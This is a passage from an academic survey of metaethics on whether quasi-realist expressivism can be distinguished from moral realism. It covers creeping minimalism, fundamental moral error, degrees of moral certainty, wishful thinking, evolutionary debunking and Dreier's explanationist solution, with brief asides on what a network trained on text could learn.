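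The second problem arises even if minimalism is false, provided that an expressivist can coherently hold it. Ruth then has to say what she asserts and Quentin doesn't. Akhlaghi considers this problem more serious because it needs weaker assumptions, confronts more people and does not go away when someone rejects minimalism. He argues that it has no "non-parochial" solution, by which he means one that both sides can accept:

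- **Premise 1.** The second problem has a non-parochial solution only if bifurcation provides one.
- **Premise 2.** Bifurcation provides one only if both non-minimalist realists and minimalist expressivists can accept it.
- **Premise 3.** Minimalist expressivists cannot accept it.
- **Conclusion.** The second problem has no non-parochial solution.

The second premise more or less follows from what "non-parochial" means, and the third just states Quentin's refusal, so the argument's success depends on the first. Akhlaghi defends it by arguing that only bifurcation lets Ruth use her own notion of truth to say what realism is while letting Quentin keep his.

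Dreier's own solution is an obvious candidate for a counterexample. It locates the difference in what explains the content of moral judgements, without relying on any of the disputed notions. Akhlaghi replies that some philosophers think such explanations are incompatible with minimalism, and that even if they are compatible, some realists will reject the solution. A realist may hold that corresponding to moral reality is part of what it is for a moral claim to be true, and that believing this is part of what makes her a realist. She will think that Dreier has located the difference in the wrong place. A non-parochial solution has to satisfy her too, even if other realists might accept Dreier's.

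This standard is very demanding. A Catholic and a Lutheran may disagree about whether grace or the papacy is the heart of their dispute, but both know that only one of them accepts the Pope's authority. Similarly, Ruth could think that Dreier omits the most important part of realism and still agree that he has found a difference between her and Quentin. Akhlaghi says that realists like her will find such solutions "implausible, unnecessary, or incomplete", but an incomplete account of a difference can still be correct. The first premise is plausible if a solution must capture what each side regards as essential, but it looks doubtful if a solution only has to identify a difference that both sides can recognise. Even then, a defender of Dreier would have to show that his explanations are compatible with minimalism.

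We can also easily tell Ruth and Quentin apart by what they say about truth. She says it is a substantial relation between sentences and the world, and he doesn't. Quentin can report this difference even if he can't make sense of her claim, just as someone baffled by talk of astral planes can still tell who believes in them. But this distinguishes them by their views on truth, not morality, and it would group a realist who is also a minimalist about truth with Quentin. A network trained on philosophy journals could learn who says what about truth without gaining any evidence about what "wrong" means.

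Akhlaghi leaves open whether a solution has to be non-parochial, but he says that if it does, the distinction cannot be recovered. In his later paper, *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier surveys several ways of drawing the distinction and allows that different ones may be best for different purposes.

### Stopping the creep at the start

Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith try to stop the process at its first step. In *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994), they argue that truth-aptness, a sentence's capacity to be true or false, is not minimal, whether or not truth is. We can use the truth schema to interpret "'P' is true" once we have a suitable sentence to put in place of "P", but not to work out which sentences are suitable. "Shut the door" clearly isn't, and Ayer thought that "Stealing is wrong" wasn't either.

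Crispin Wright proposed an undemanding test that moral sentences pass. Oppy explains in *Minimalism, Fiction and Ethical Truth* that a sentence passes if it has the declarative form that lets it be embedded under "not", "if" and "believes that", and if there are norms for using it appropriately.

Jackson, Oppy and Smith think this test neglects the connection between truth-aptness and belief. If a sentence is truth-apt, meaning it can be true or false, it gives the content of a possible belief, and anyone who sincerely asserts it expresses that belief. Beliefs respond to evidence and guide people towards what they want, and grammar can't settle whether the state behind "Cruelty is wrong" does the same. If that state works more like a desire, the sentence is not truth-apt, even if minimalism about truth is correct.

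Quentin will answer with his schema, on which a sentence expresses a belief if and only if it is truth-apt, but his critics can accept that schema too. He infers from a sentence's grammar that it is truth-apt, and then concludes that the state it expresses is a belief, while his critics want to know first whether the state is a belief. So minimalism about truth does not by itself lead to minimalism about belief, and Quentin needs a separate argument for the step from truth-aptness to belief. If he can't find one, he would have to stop calling moral claims true and go back to explaining away what people ordinarily say.

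Oppy objects that Wright's test is too permissive. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" has the right grammar, and there are clear norms for using it. If that were enough for "Sherlock Holmes" to refer to something, fictional characters would exist. Minimalists therefore need a way to avoid this commitment, and Oppy argues that error theorists and non-cognitivists can adapt the same techniques to ethics. This shows that a person can decline to join the sequence, though Quentin has already joined it willingly.

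Billy Dunaway denies that expressivists can accept everything realists say, even if they adopt minimalism. Realists often hold that if Ted believes lying is wrong, then Ted stands in the belief relation to the proposition that lying is wrong. Quentin might accept this sentence by taking it to mean that Ted is in the state of mind that "Lying is wrong" expresses. But the sentence also implies that Ted is somehow related to the proposition. Dunaway argues that to preserve such implications, Quentin must match the two sentences part by part, so that "the proposition that lying is wrong" means "the state of mind that 'Lying is wrong' expresses" and "stands in the belief relation to" means "is in".

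Ruth then adds that propositions do not depend on minds. On Quentin's interpretation, she has said that a state of mind does not depend on minds, so he has to disagree. He could reply that he means a *type* of state, which might exist even if nobody were ever in it. But then he has to accept that Ted stands in the belief relation to a type of mental state, and Ruth will probably deny that, since she thinks people believe propositions. Either way, one of them accepts a sentence that the other rejects.

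The argument is ingenious, but it depends on treating minimalist claims as translations. Horwich explains the meaning of "true" by people's readiness to accept instances of the schema, not by translating it into other words, and a quasi-realist could try something similar for "proposition". The disputed sentences also belong to the theory of propositions and hardly ever come up when people argue about lying.

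Dunaway makes a narrower point that is harder to answer, which is that minimalism about the property of goodness is really minimalism about *having* that property. It makes "Generosity has the property of being good" equivalent to "Generosity is good". But it doesn't cover "Goodness is a constituent of the proposition that generosity is good", because that sentence doesn't call anything good. Quentin must either explain such sentences or give a reason to reject them that has nothing to do with ethics.

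### Moral realism as a moral view

Some philosophers accept that the two views merge. Ronald Dworkin thought that there is no neutral standpoint from which philosophers can assess morality, and that anyone who tries to take one ends up making moral claims. Kramer (2017) defends much of Dworkin's case in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*.

Dworkin's example is affirmative action in university admissions, which may be wrong, required or neither. An error theorist denies both that it is wrong and that it is required, so it seems he must say that it is neither. But that is itself a moral position, which some educators defend on moral grounds. Michael Smith objected that error theorists also deny that anything is morally permissible. Kramer replies that they have no reason to, because Mackie objected to properties that require something of people, and a permission doesn't.

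An error theorist could still say that moral words don't apply to human conduct, just as Jupiter's orbit is neither permissible nor impermissible. Kramer thinks the error theorist would then still have to accept "It is not the case that the Khmer Rouge acted wrongly", which is disturbing enough. Presumably the error theorist will answer that this sentence sounds monstrous only if we hear it as an excuse.

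Dworkin argues that expressivists must deny something realists affirm, and do so without taking a moral stand. He thinks they can't do both, since any claim that a moral judgement is or isn't true is itself a moral judgement. Smith replies that expressivists now concede that moral judgements are true or false and express beliefs, but deny that these beliefs are like the belief that grass is green. On their view, moral beliefs consist entirely of desires about non-moral matters. Smith points out that this view is compatible with thinking that lying is wrong, and concludes that it is a philosophical view rather than a moral one.

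Kramer answers that very abstract moral doctrines are also compatible with a wide range of particular judgements. They are, but that doesn't show that a claim about what beliefs consist of is a moral one. He also says Smith assumes that anyone who thinks an act is wrong must be at least slightly disposed to avoid it. Kramer rejects that assumption and argues that it has moral implications of its own. Even so, Smith seems to have found something Ruth and Quentin could disagree about while agreeing on every moral question.

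Kramer reconciles them by dividing Blackburn's view in two. When Blackburn says that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought, and defends this on moral grounds, Kramer thinks he is simply a moral realist and the "quasi" is unnecessary. Kramer's own realism uses a minimalist notion of truth. He takes the expressivist part to explain what people achieve by making moral claims in declarative sentences, such as coordinating their conduct, and not what the claims mean. He compares it to H. L. A. Hart's work on law. Hart imagined a society without rules for identifying, changing and applying its laws, in order to show what such rules do for us, without saying whether any particular legal system was good.

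Realism and this kind of expressivism are compatible because they answer different questions. But Kramer also says that the contents of moral judgements are irreducibly normative propositions, and that expressivism is misguided as a theory of meaning. He therefore sides with Ruth over Quentin on the original question, and keeps expressivism only as an answer to a different one.

### Two communities that talk alike

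Streumer's argument that little is at stake does not require expressivists to change the subject. He starts with a crude form of reductive realism, on which calling something "wrong" ascribes to it the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. Suppose Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't. The theory seems to imply that both can be right about whether lying is wrong. Most people think at least one of them must be mistaken, and that lying would still be wrong even if we hadn't thought so.

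Quasi-realists interpret those two claims as expressing attitudes. The second, for example, may express disapproval of lying even in circumstances where we wouldn't disapprove of it. Streumer points out that the reductive realist can copy this by saying that the claim ascribes to lying the property of being something the user disapproves of even in those circumstances. The realist can also take "the user" to be whoever is assessing the judgement. Then Fred will count his own judgement true and Susan's false, and Susan will do the reverse, which is the pattern that expressivism and minimalism together produce.

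Imagine two communities that are exactly alike, except that quasi-realism is true of one and this reductive realism is true of the other. You belong to one of them and want to know which. People in both have the same attitudes and accept the same moral sentences. They also make the same inferences, if expressivists can solve the Frege–Geach problem. If you ask whether lying is wrong *because* people disapprove of it, people in both communities will say no, it is wrong because it undermines trust.

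Streumer expects differences in motivation to be too small to show whether someone disapproves of an action or only believes that they do. Disapproval is more closely tied to action than that belief is, but a plausible quasi-realism has to allow for people who don't act on their moral judgements. Asking people which theory describes them is also unlikely to help, because most won't understand the question and philosophers will disagree about the answer.

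Streumer suggests that the difference may not matter philosophically, and that linguists may find both theories equally admissible interpretations of the same facts. If what people mean depends only on the usage and psychology that the two communities share, then they are a single community described in two ways. If it depends on something else, the theories could differ even though nobody in either community could find out which was true, and a network trained on the communities' writing would be no better able to find out.

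However, Ruth does not belong to either community. She thinks cruelty is wrong regardless of who is assessing it, so she was not defending a theory on which "wrong" means "disapproved of by the assessor". Streumer acknowledges that robust realists will find the same thing missing from both communities. Neither theory rules out that Fred's judgement is accurate when assessed from his perspective and Susan's is accurate when assessed from hers. Streumer thinks that quasi-realist moves make this hard to notice from the inside. To show that she means something more, Ruth needs a sentence that she can accept and Quentin has to reject.

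## Sentences on which a quasi-realist might have to speak differently

Quentin has so far accepted almost every sentence that Ruth has tried on him. The exceptions were about propositions, which hardly anybody discusses outside philosophy. Five arguments from critics of quasi-realism supply more promising sentences that Ruth could try next.

Even a sentence that Quentin couldn't say might not help a network that learns from text. People might hardly ever write it, or they might accept or reject it because of their philosophical opinions, which don't necessarily reveal what moral words mean in their language.

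### Errors that no reflection would uncover

Ruth begins with "I might be wrong about this even if no improvement in my outlook would ever change my mind."

Quentin treats moral doubt as the thought that some improvement in his outlook might change his mind. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that this covers many of our worries about moral error, but he thinks it fails to cover fundamental error. A person's moral view is stable if it would survive every change that the person would regard as an improvement. A fundamental error is a stable view that is mistaken.

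Suppose Boris's view that cruelty is harmless fun is stable. Quentin can still call it a mistake, but he seems unable to suspect himself of the same thing:

1. A moral view of mine is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to drop it.
2. No improvement would lead me to drop a stable view.
3. So none of my stable views is mistaken.

Quentin therefore knows, before considering any moral question, that he is safe from a kind of error that Boris can make. Boris can say the same about himself. Ruth has no such guarantee. She thinks the moral facts don't depend on where anyone's reflection would end, so hers could end in the wrong place.

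Blackburn replied in 2009 that he had never put forward the first premise. He had described what people are doing when they worry about being wrong, and had not defined being wrong. "Whatever I would still believe after every improvement is true" is a claim about which moral views are correct, and a rather conceited one, so a quasi-realist can reject it. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022) likewise hold, in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, that a theory of moral language doesn't have to say which moral views are in error, because that is a moral question.

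This answers Egan's argument as stated, but Köhler pointed out in an earlier paper that we can restate the challenge by asking what state of mind Quentin is in when he judges that one of his stable views may be mistaken. If moral doubt is the fear that an improvement would overturn a view, then Quentin fears that an improvement would overturn a view that no improvement would overturn. Unlike Ruth's doubt, that fear makes no sense.

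Quentin can make some progress by doubting his own idea of improvement. He might worry that he grew up among people who admired the wrong qualities, so that what he counts as becoming wiser is really becoming more callous. But it is hard to say which of his attitudes this worry expresses if none of them would ever lead him to correct the fault.

Bob Beddor's solution separates doubt from improvement. On his analysis, someone who says "I believe lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty. Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans suggest how this could work. Quentin can give most of his confidence to plans that forbid lying and a little to plans that allow it, while being quite sure that he will never change his mind, perhaps because he has heard all the arguments. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, also notes that Egan's objection refutes quasi-realism as a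 whole only if Blackburn's account of doubt is the only one a quasi-realist could give.

Other replies ask how much Quentin needs to accommodate. Horgan and Timmons argue that quasi-realists can do without certain thoughts about their own fallibility. Köhler says more generally that expressivists have to make sense of what people say in ordinary moral practice, but don't have to capture what other metaethicists say. James Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), thinks we can weaken the charge of smugness by considering what sort of vice smugness is. Presumably a man who listens to his critics and often changes his mind isn't smug merely because a philosopher can derive an awkward conclusion about him.

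People often write "I could be wrong", and fairly often "I can't imagine changing my mind, but I could be wrong". Quentin can say both. Egan's case requires a writer to rule out every possible improvement, which people outside philosophy almost never do. The closest example may be a Calvinist who thinks the Fall has corrupted everyone's conscience, and who can fear an error that no reflection of his own would uncover. But he also thinks that God's grace would uncover it, and he would certainly regard that as an improvement.

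### How sure, how bad and how settled

Beddor's reply assumes that expressivists can make sense of being more or less sure that something is wrong. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that they can't. Ruth's next sentence comes from his argument: "I'm not sure that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, but if it is, it's very wrong."

Smith noticed that moral judgements vary in certainty, importance and stability. Quentin may be certain that it is wrong to take the last biscuit without asking and only half convinced that it is wrong to boil lobsters, even though the biscuit hardly matters and the lobsters might matter a great deal. Someone who turned against boiling lobsters after watching a documentary last night may be as confident as someone who has read about crustacean nervous systems for years, but the next clever argument is more likely to shake the first person's confidence.

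Ruth can explain all this easily. Certainty is how confident she is in a belief, importance is part of what she believes, and stability is how well her confidence holds up as she learns more. Desires and similar attitudes seem to have only two dimensions, strength and stability. If the strength of Quentin's disapproval stands for importance, nothing is left to stand for certainty, and vice versa.

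He can't combine badness and certainty into one number either. Suppose he is certain that taking the biscuit is wrong and rates its badness at 2. He is only 10% sure that boiling lobsters is wrong, but if it is, he rates its badness at 20. If he multiplies badness by certainty to get the strength of his disapproval, he gets 2 for both. He might be equally reluctant to do either, but he would say different things about them, and only the lobster question would seem to him worth investigating.

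Lenman and Ridge replied by making moral judgement partly a matter of ordinary belief. Roughly, Quentin might be committed to following the advice of a well-informed, sympathetic version of himself, and also believe that this adviser would object to boiling lobsters. His certainty is then his confidence about what the adviser would say, and importance is how strongly the adviser would object. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued that these replies don't work. An obvious difficulty is that Quentin might know what the adviser would say and still be unsure whether to accept it.

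Andrew Sepielli accounted for both dimensions without adding a belief. He used Schroeder's idea that to think an act wrong is to be for blaming people for it. Both the being for and the blaming can come in degrees. Quentin is strongly for blaming people mildly if they take the last biscuit, and weakly for blaming people severely if they boil lobsters. Sepielli also argued that any expressivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem will have enough structure to do something similar.

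This looks like the right kind of answer, but Quentin still has to show that the strength of being for something behaves like confidence. If he is 30% sure that boiling lobsters is wrong, he ought to be 70% sure that it isn't. It is harder to see why degrees of favouring should add up in this way than why degrees of belief should.

A network would often encounter sentences like Ruth's. People write that something is "probably fine", "certainly rude" or "possibly monstrous", and they distinguish how sure they are, which changes with the evidence, from how bad they think something is, which changes with the number of victims. But Quentin writes like that too, and the dispute is about whether his theory can explain why. If expressivists could never explain it, ordinary text would count against them. Since that text already exists, resolving the dispute depends more on a better theory of attitudes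 than on collecting more text.

### From "wrong" to a fact about Nora

Ruth suspects somebody has read her diary. She says, "Nora never does anything wrong, and reading someone's diary is wrong, so Nora didn't read mine." The conclusion is about what Nora did, and one of the premises is a moral judgement.

Dorr (2002), in *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, argued that expressivists would have trouble with such inferences even if they solved the Frege–Geach problem. His example involves a man named Edgar, who reasons as follows:

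- If lying is wrong, liars will be punished after death.
- Lying is wrong.
- So liars will be punished after death.

Suppose Edgar accepts the conditional first, when he has no view about lying and no other evidence about the afterlife. Later he becomes convinced that lying is wrong and draws the conclusion. On Ruth's view, he has inferred it from two beliefs. On Quentin's, Edgar has come to disapprove of lying, and he has changed his mind about what happens after death because of that change in attitude. That looks like wishful thinking, which most people regard as irrational.

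Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans show the oddity. The example needs two worlds, one in which liars are punished after death and one in which they aren't, and two plans, one that forbids lying and one that allows it. Edgar's conditional rules out only the pair that combines no punishment with the plan that forbids lying. The only other pair without punishment has the plan that allows lying, so when Edgar decides against that plan, he also rules out the world without punishment. The argument is valid, but Edgar has settled a question of fact by deciding how to live.

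Schroeder (2009), in *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking*, presents this as a dilemma. If expressivists call Edgar's inference irrational, they condemn reasoning that seems sensible. If they call it rational, they allow that people can sometimes form beliefs about the world on the basis of something like a desire. He points out that the argument's validity doesn't solve the problem, because a person who notices that two premises imply a conclusion can give up a premise instead. Someone who says "If the moon is made of green cheese, I'm a billy goat" would drop that conditional, not infer that he was a goat, if he came to believe that the moon was made of green cheese. Expressivists need to explain why Edgar may accept the conclusion rather than give up a premise.

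David Enoch thinks Edgar has factual evidence that he hasn't mentioned. Once Edgar disapproves of lying, he can notice this ordinary fact about himself. He then needs only the premise that if he disapproves of lying, liars will be punished. Enoch argues that whatever justified the original conditional will also justify this one. For example, if Edgar had observed that all the wrong acts he knew of led to punishment, he would also have observed that the acts he disapproved of did.

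Schroeder replies that the same reasoning would support the conclusion that an act is wrong if and only if Edgar disapproves of it, which even Edgar should find hard to believe. People can also be wrong about their own attitudes. In one of Schroeder's cases, a psychotherapist has persuaded Edgar that he disapproves of pornography when he doesn't. If Edgar thinks that people who look at it go unpunished, he has a counterexample to "Whatever I disapprove of leads to punishment" but not to "Whatever is wrong leads to punishment".

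Lenman looks for the missing evidence in Edgar's reasons for accepting the premises. In his example, Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments. Suppose that breaking them is wrong, that nothing else is, and that looking at a woman lustfully breaks one. Then looking lustfully is wrong and Derek does nothing wrong, so Derek doesn't look lustfully. But this conclusion already follows, without any mention of wrongness, from the facts that Derek keeps the commandments and that lustful looks break one. Lenman thinks that every sensible inference of this kind is backed by facts that imply its conclusion in this way, and that an inference without such backing is irrational whether or not expressivism is true.

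But Derek's admirer has a complete theory of right and wrong, and most people don't. Schroeder objects that Lenman's solution requires everyone's justified moral views to rest on such a theory. Ruth may think that reading diaries is wrong without being able to say what all wrong acts have in common. She may also believe, on the word of Nora's grandmother, that Nora never does anything wrong. Enoch suggests that in cases of testimony the useful premise concerns what the witness thinks is wrong. That seems right here, because if Ruth learned that the grandmother saw no harm in reading other people's diaries, she would stop relying on the grandmother's word about Nora, and so would Quentin. Schroeder doubts, though, that Enoch's treatment of testimony works in general.

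He suggests that expressivists might do better to accept that Edgar reasons from an attitude, but deny that this is anything like wishful thinking. A wishful thinker believes something because he wants it to be true, whereas Edgar may dread the punishment of liars, particularly if he is a liar himself. To defend this reply, expressivists would have to say what is wrong with wishful thinking and what state of mind Edgar's conditional expresses. They would probably also need an account of what counts as evidence for a moral judgement, and Schroeder thinks it may be premature to attempt a solution without one. Patterson (2023) recasts the problem in terms of two kinds of justification and argues that several prominent replies still fail.

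Inferences like Ruth's turn up in gossip, character references and detective stories, so a network would learn to make them. It would also learn that people criticise wishful thinking, with remarks such as "You only believe that because you'd like it to be true", but don't say this to someone who reasons as Ruth does about Nora. Quentin makes the same inference and doesn't call it wishful thinking either. As with Smith's argument, the text contains something that expressivists have to explain, but Quentin and Ruth don't differ on any sentence in it.

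### Why our judgements would match the truth

Dorr's problem is about reasoning from morality to the facts. Street's is about how people came to be right about morality, and Ruth's sentence for it is "It's no coincidence that careful people mostly get moral questions right."

Evolution probably shaped some of our moral views. For example, a tendency to think incest wrong may have spread because it kept our ancestors from inbreeding. Sinclair and Chamberlain note that this explanation depends on what the belief made people do. Whether incest is wrong plays no part in it, so the tendency would have spread even if the belief had been false. Ruth thinks that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, so she has to explain how a process unaffected by those facts left people with largely correct beliefs about them.

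Emotivists like Ayer could ignore this problem, but Street argues that Quentin can't, because he has accepted Ruth's claims about mind-independence and moral knowledge. Street herself avoids it by holding that moral truth depends on our attitudes, so it is no surprise that the two agree.

Gibbard replied that he can defend our moral judgements only by making moral judgements. For example, evolution led us to care about our children, and caring about one's children is good, so in that respect evolution led us well. He thinks anyone who asks for more has misunderstood what moral claims do. People who plan have to put some trust in their own ability to plan, because they can't step outside all planning to check it. He says the realism he wants to imitate doesn't include the idea that moral facts cause us to know about them.

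It is natural to find this unsatisfying, because a member of a species that ate its young could reason in the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. Street's opponents can rightly say that such creatures would be wrong, but that doesn't explain why we, rather than they, ended up with true moral beliefs. Dreier shows what is missing by comparing moral beliefs with beliefs about temperature. We explain why people are mostly right about how hot things are by saying that their skin is sensitive to heat and that creatures with bad detectors left fewer descendants, not by going through their beliefs and explaining why each is true. Golub, in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, makes a related objection to Gibbard's answer: the challenge already grants that our moral beliefs are mostly true, so it doesn't help to argue that they are.

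Dreier tried to show that quasi-realists don't face the problem at all. His argument starts with people who have likes and dislikes but no words for expressing them. There is no question yet of how their attitudes came to match the truth. They then acquire such words one at a time, until they talk about right and wrong as we do. No new word commits them to anything beyond the attitudes they started with, so it is hard to see where the problem could have come in. Golub agrees that the new words don't introduce the problem, and concludes that it was there from the beginning. By Quentin's own minimalist standards, the original attitudes already count as beliefs, and Quentin thinks most of them are true.

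Sinclair and Chamberlain think that Quentin can answer the question. They ask why moral beliefs tend to be true when people form them by well-informed, impartial reflection, and they answer in three steps:

1. Whether an act is right or wrong depends on certain other features of it, such as whether it causes pain.
2. Well-informed, impartial reflection generally makes people aware of those features.
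3. When people become aware of them in that way, they generally respond with appropriate moral beliefs.

So careful people tend to be right because they are responding to what makes acts right or wrong. The first step is a moral claim, but Sinclair and Chamberlain point out that nobody can explain why our senses are reliable without making claims about eyes and light that we learned through our senses. Any of the three steps could turn out to be false. Sinclair and Chamberlain count this in the theory's favour, since no way of forming moral opinions should come with a guarantee.

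Much of the explanation depends on the third step, because only someone with moral views can say which responses are appropriate. The cannibals could fill in the three steps with features of their own. But Ruth would have to rely on moral claims at a similar point, unless she thinks that moral facts have causal powers. Some naturalist realists think they do, and may have a better explanation than either Quentin or a realist who thinks moral facts have no causal powers.

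Quentin can therefore accept Ruth's sentence and more ordinary ones like it, such as "People turned against slavery because it was wrong." Following Sinclair and Chamberlain, he takes "wrong" here to pick out the features that he thinks made slavery wrong, such as the suffering it caused. The sentence is then an ordinary historical claim that those features moved people to oppose slavery.

He does reject "Our moral judgement has the function of tracking moral facts, as our sense of heat has the function of tracking temperature." Golub thinks this rejection is what helps quasi-realists, because we should demand a tracking explanation only where the function of thought is to track something. People who write about slavery don't usually take a position on the function of moral thought. Sinclair and Chamberlain doubt that ordinary speakers assume it has a tracking function, and Golub observes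 that non-naturalist realists have also objected to judging moral beliefs by standards borrowed from perception. So even among philosophers, some realists would join Quentin in rejecting the sentence about tracking.

### Lewis and the preface

David Lewis made a simpler suggestion in "Quasi-Realism Is Fictionalism" (2005). He allowed that a quasi-realist might repeat everything a realist says about morality, but the quasi-realist first explains what he is doing, and the realist won't repeat that explanation. Quentin might explain, "We can explain everything about what moral words mean without mentioning moral facts."

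Lewis compared this preface to a fictionalist's disclaimer. A lecturer on Sherlock Holmes may say once that she is talking about the stories. After that she can say that Holmes lived in Baker Street, and nobody takes her to be asserting that he existed. A moral fictionalist similarly announces that we are going to speak as if moral realism were true, and then talks like a realist. Lewis thought Quentin's preface had the same effect. If Quentin later insists that cruelty is really, truly wrong and that he isn't pretending, the preface covers that too, just as it would be covered if the lecturer said that Holmes was a real detective and not an invention of Watson's.

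Blackburn answered in "Quasi-Realism no Fictionalism", in the same volume. Someone who pretends that there is a burglar downstairs knows what it would be like to believe it, and knows that he doesn't. A fictionalist about morality likewise needs a contrast between really judging that cruelty is wrong and going along with the story that it is. If expressivism is correct, Quentin's disapproval of cruelty is his judgement that it is wrong, so there is no further belief for him to pretend to have.

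Blackburn seems right about this. A linguist might begin a lecture by explaining that "Good morning" doesn't describe anything. When she says "Good morning" to a student afterwards, she is greeting him and not pretending to. Explaining in a preface what people do with certain words doesn't cancel what someone later does with them. Lewis's comparison better fits an error theorist, who might well need a disclaimer if she goes on calling things wrong because it is useful.

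But Lewis was right that Quentin asserts something that Ruth denies. She thinks moral words mean what they do because they pick out moral properties, so she can't accept the preface. Quentin can't give it up without giving up expressivism, and he can't easily treat it as another moral claim, because he means it as an account of how moral claims work. Only philosophers and people who have read them write prefaces like this.

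### Which of them would reach ordinary text

| Sentence | Who writes it | What Quentin does with it |
|---|---|---|
| "I might be wrong about this even if no improvement in my outlook would ever change my mind." | Philosophers, almost exclusively | Has learned to say it, though expressivists disagree about how to explain it |
| "I'm not sure that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, but if it is, it's very wrong." | Anyone | Says it, and has to explain how attitudes can have both dimensions |
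| "Nora never does anything wrong, and reading someone's diary is wrong, so Nora didn't read mine." | Anyone | Says it, and has to explain why it is reasonable |
| "It's no coincidence that careful people mostly get moral questions right." | Mostly philosophers, though historians write similar things | Has learned to say it, without claiming that moral thought tracks moral facts |
| "We can explain everything about what moral words mean without mentioning moral facts." | Philosophers | Asserts it, while Ruth denies it |

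Quentin also writes the sentences that ordinary people write. They could count against expressivism only if no theory of attitudes can explain them, and the replies to Smith and Dorr are good enough that nobody should be confident of that. An emotivist would have found Egan's and Street's sentences senseless, but quasi-realists have since worked out ways of saying them. A philosophy library would record this change in expressivist theory, but the record wouldn't show that the word "wrong" had changed its meaning.

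Ruth and Quentin openly disagree only in their prefaces, and that disagreement is poor evidence about what "wrong" means, because either of them could be mistaken about their own language. Suppose expressivists are right about English. Ruth learned "wrong" as a child from much the same scoldings as Quentin, so it expresses disapproval when she uses it too, and she is mistaken when she writes that moral judgements are beliefs about independent facts. A schoolteacher makes a similar mistake if she insists that English sentences can't end with a preposition but ends her own sentences with one. If realists are right about English, Quentin is mistaken, and his "wrong" ascribes a property whatever he says in his preface.

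So people can endorse or reject realism whether or not it is true of the language they speak. A library with ten realist treatises for every expressivist one shows what its philosophers believe about morality. A network trained on that library would probably become good at arguing for realism, and it would have learned this from their opinions.

Ruth could object that what speakers think they are doing helps to settle what their words mean. If people would stop using "wrong" once they came to believe there was no objective property for it to pick out, that would be some evidence that the word is meant to pick one out. But then the evidence is their readiness to drop the word, and their professions of realism add little. People who stop believing in moral facts don't seem to drop it. Mackie, for example, argued in the first part of his *Ethics* that there are no objective values, and then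 spent most of the rest of the book on how people should live.

Quentin's preface is a claim about what explains the meaning of moral words, and Dreier thinks we should look for the difference between Quentin and Ruth in that explanation.

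## Placing the difference in what explains moral meaning

Dreier offered a solution in the same 2004 paper that described creeping minimalism. He called it the "explanation" explanation, and most later solutions are variations on it. It lets Quentin keep saying everything he has learned to say. He and Ruth agree that cruelty is wrong, that this is a fact and that people believe it, but disagree about what makes it the case that somebody has said or thought such a thing. Philosophers call this general approach explanationism.

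### What it takes to say that abortion is wrong

Dreier's main example is the sentence "Edith said that abortion is wrong". It contains a moral word but isn't a moral judgement. Someone who thinks abortion is permissible can accept it, because it only reports what Edith said. Dreier calls this sentence, and similar ones such as "Judith believes that knowledge is intrinsically good", protected normative statements. They are useful here because Quentin has usually replied to Ruth by treating her claims as moral ones, and he can't easily do that with a report about Edith.

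Simpson presents the test as a blank for each side to fill in:

*Its being the case that Edith said that abortion is wrong consists in nothing more than ______.*

Ruth might write "Edith's ascribing a certain property, wrongness, to abortion". Quentin might write "Edith's expressing disapproval of abortion". He also thinks that Edith ascribed wrongness to abortion in the minimal sense. But he thinks she did so by expressing disapproval, and that wrongness played no part in giving her words their meaning.

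Minimalism doesn't obviously threaten this distinction. It commits Quentin to saying that the property of wrongness exists, but people can believe in a property without thinking that it explains anything in particular. Blackburn had written in 1993 that your "ism" is defined by "how you get to say" something rather than by what you end up saying.

The blank should be filled with an account of what it is to say that abortion is wrong, not of how people came to say such things. An evolutionary psychologist might explain why human groups acquired moral words, and Ruth and Quentin could both accept that explanation. Similarly, a historian can explain how banknotes came into use without explaining what makes a piece of paper a banknote.

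Dreier drew partly on Kit Fine's "The Question of Realism" (2001). Fine thought a claim could be true without describing how things are in reality, in the metaphysician's sense. He connects reality with grounding, which offers a reply to Quentin, who will suspect that "in reality" only adds emphasis, like "really". One truth grounds another if the second consists in nothing more than the first. For example, a couple's being married consists in nothing more than one of them being married to the other, so a metaphysician who lists the fact that one is married to the other need not add that the couple is married. To find out whether moral facts belong on the list, we can ask whether we need them to ground other truths.

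We learn more by asking what grounds truths about people, such as the truth about what Edith said, than by asking what grounds the wrongness of cruelty. If we have to mention wrongness to account for what Edith said, we have some reason to count it as part of reality, but we lose that reason if her attitudes are enough. Asking what grounds the wrongness of cruelty doesn't help, since Ruth and Quentin can both answer that cruelty is wrong because of the suffering it causes, and Quentin will mean this as a moral claim.

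### Beliefs with no fact to match

Matthew Chrisman objected in 2008 that Dreier's test goes wrong with false beliefs. Suppose Boris believes that cruelty is permissible. Ruth thinks he is mistaken, so she thinks there is no fact that cruelty is permissible, and she can't say that his belief consists in a relation to that fact. She would then be a realist only about true moral beliefs. But Boris can hold his belief without being right, and Ruth presumably wants to explain it in the same way as her own.

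She could appeal to the property of permissibility. Plenty of other things are permissible, so the property exists, and Boris can be related to it even when he misapplies it. But not every error theorist can appeal to a moral property. Simpson reports that Jonas Olson accepts that there are moral properties that nothing has, while Streumer does not, though both are error theorists. If Streumer fills in the blank without mentioning wrongness, Dreier's test groups him with Quentin, even though he agrees with Ruth about what moral sentences do.

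The same difficulty arises outside ethics. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed in a planet called Vulcan, closer to the sun than Mercury. Vulcan doesn't exist, so his belief didn't consist in a relation to it. But it was still an ordinary factual belief, and nobody would explain it as a non-cognitive attitude.

Dreier replied in 2018 that his test still separates realists from everyone else, since error theorists are antirealists too. That is true, but someone who wants to know what moral words mean will want a test that groups Mackie with Ruth.

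Simpson therefore contrasts expressivism with representationalism rather than with realism. Representationalists hold that the content of moral language is best explained by the fact that it represents something. Ruth can now say that Boris represents cruelty as permissible, even though it isn't. An error theorist can say the same without believing in any moral properties.

Chrisman had considered this move and thought that minimalism ruled it out, because Quentin also says that Boris represents cruelty as permissible. Simpson answers that the two sides put the same claims in a different order:

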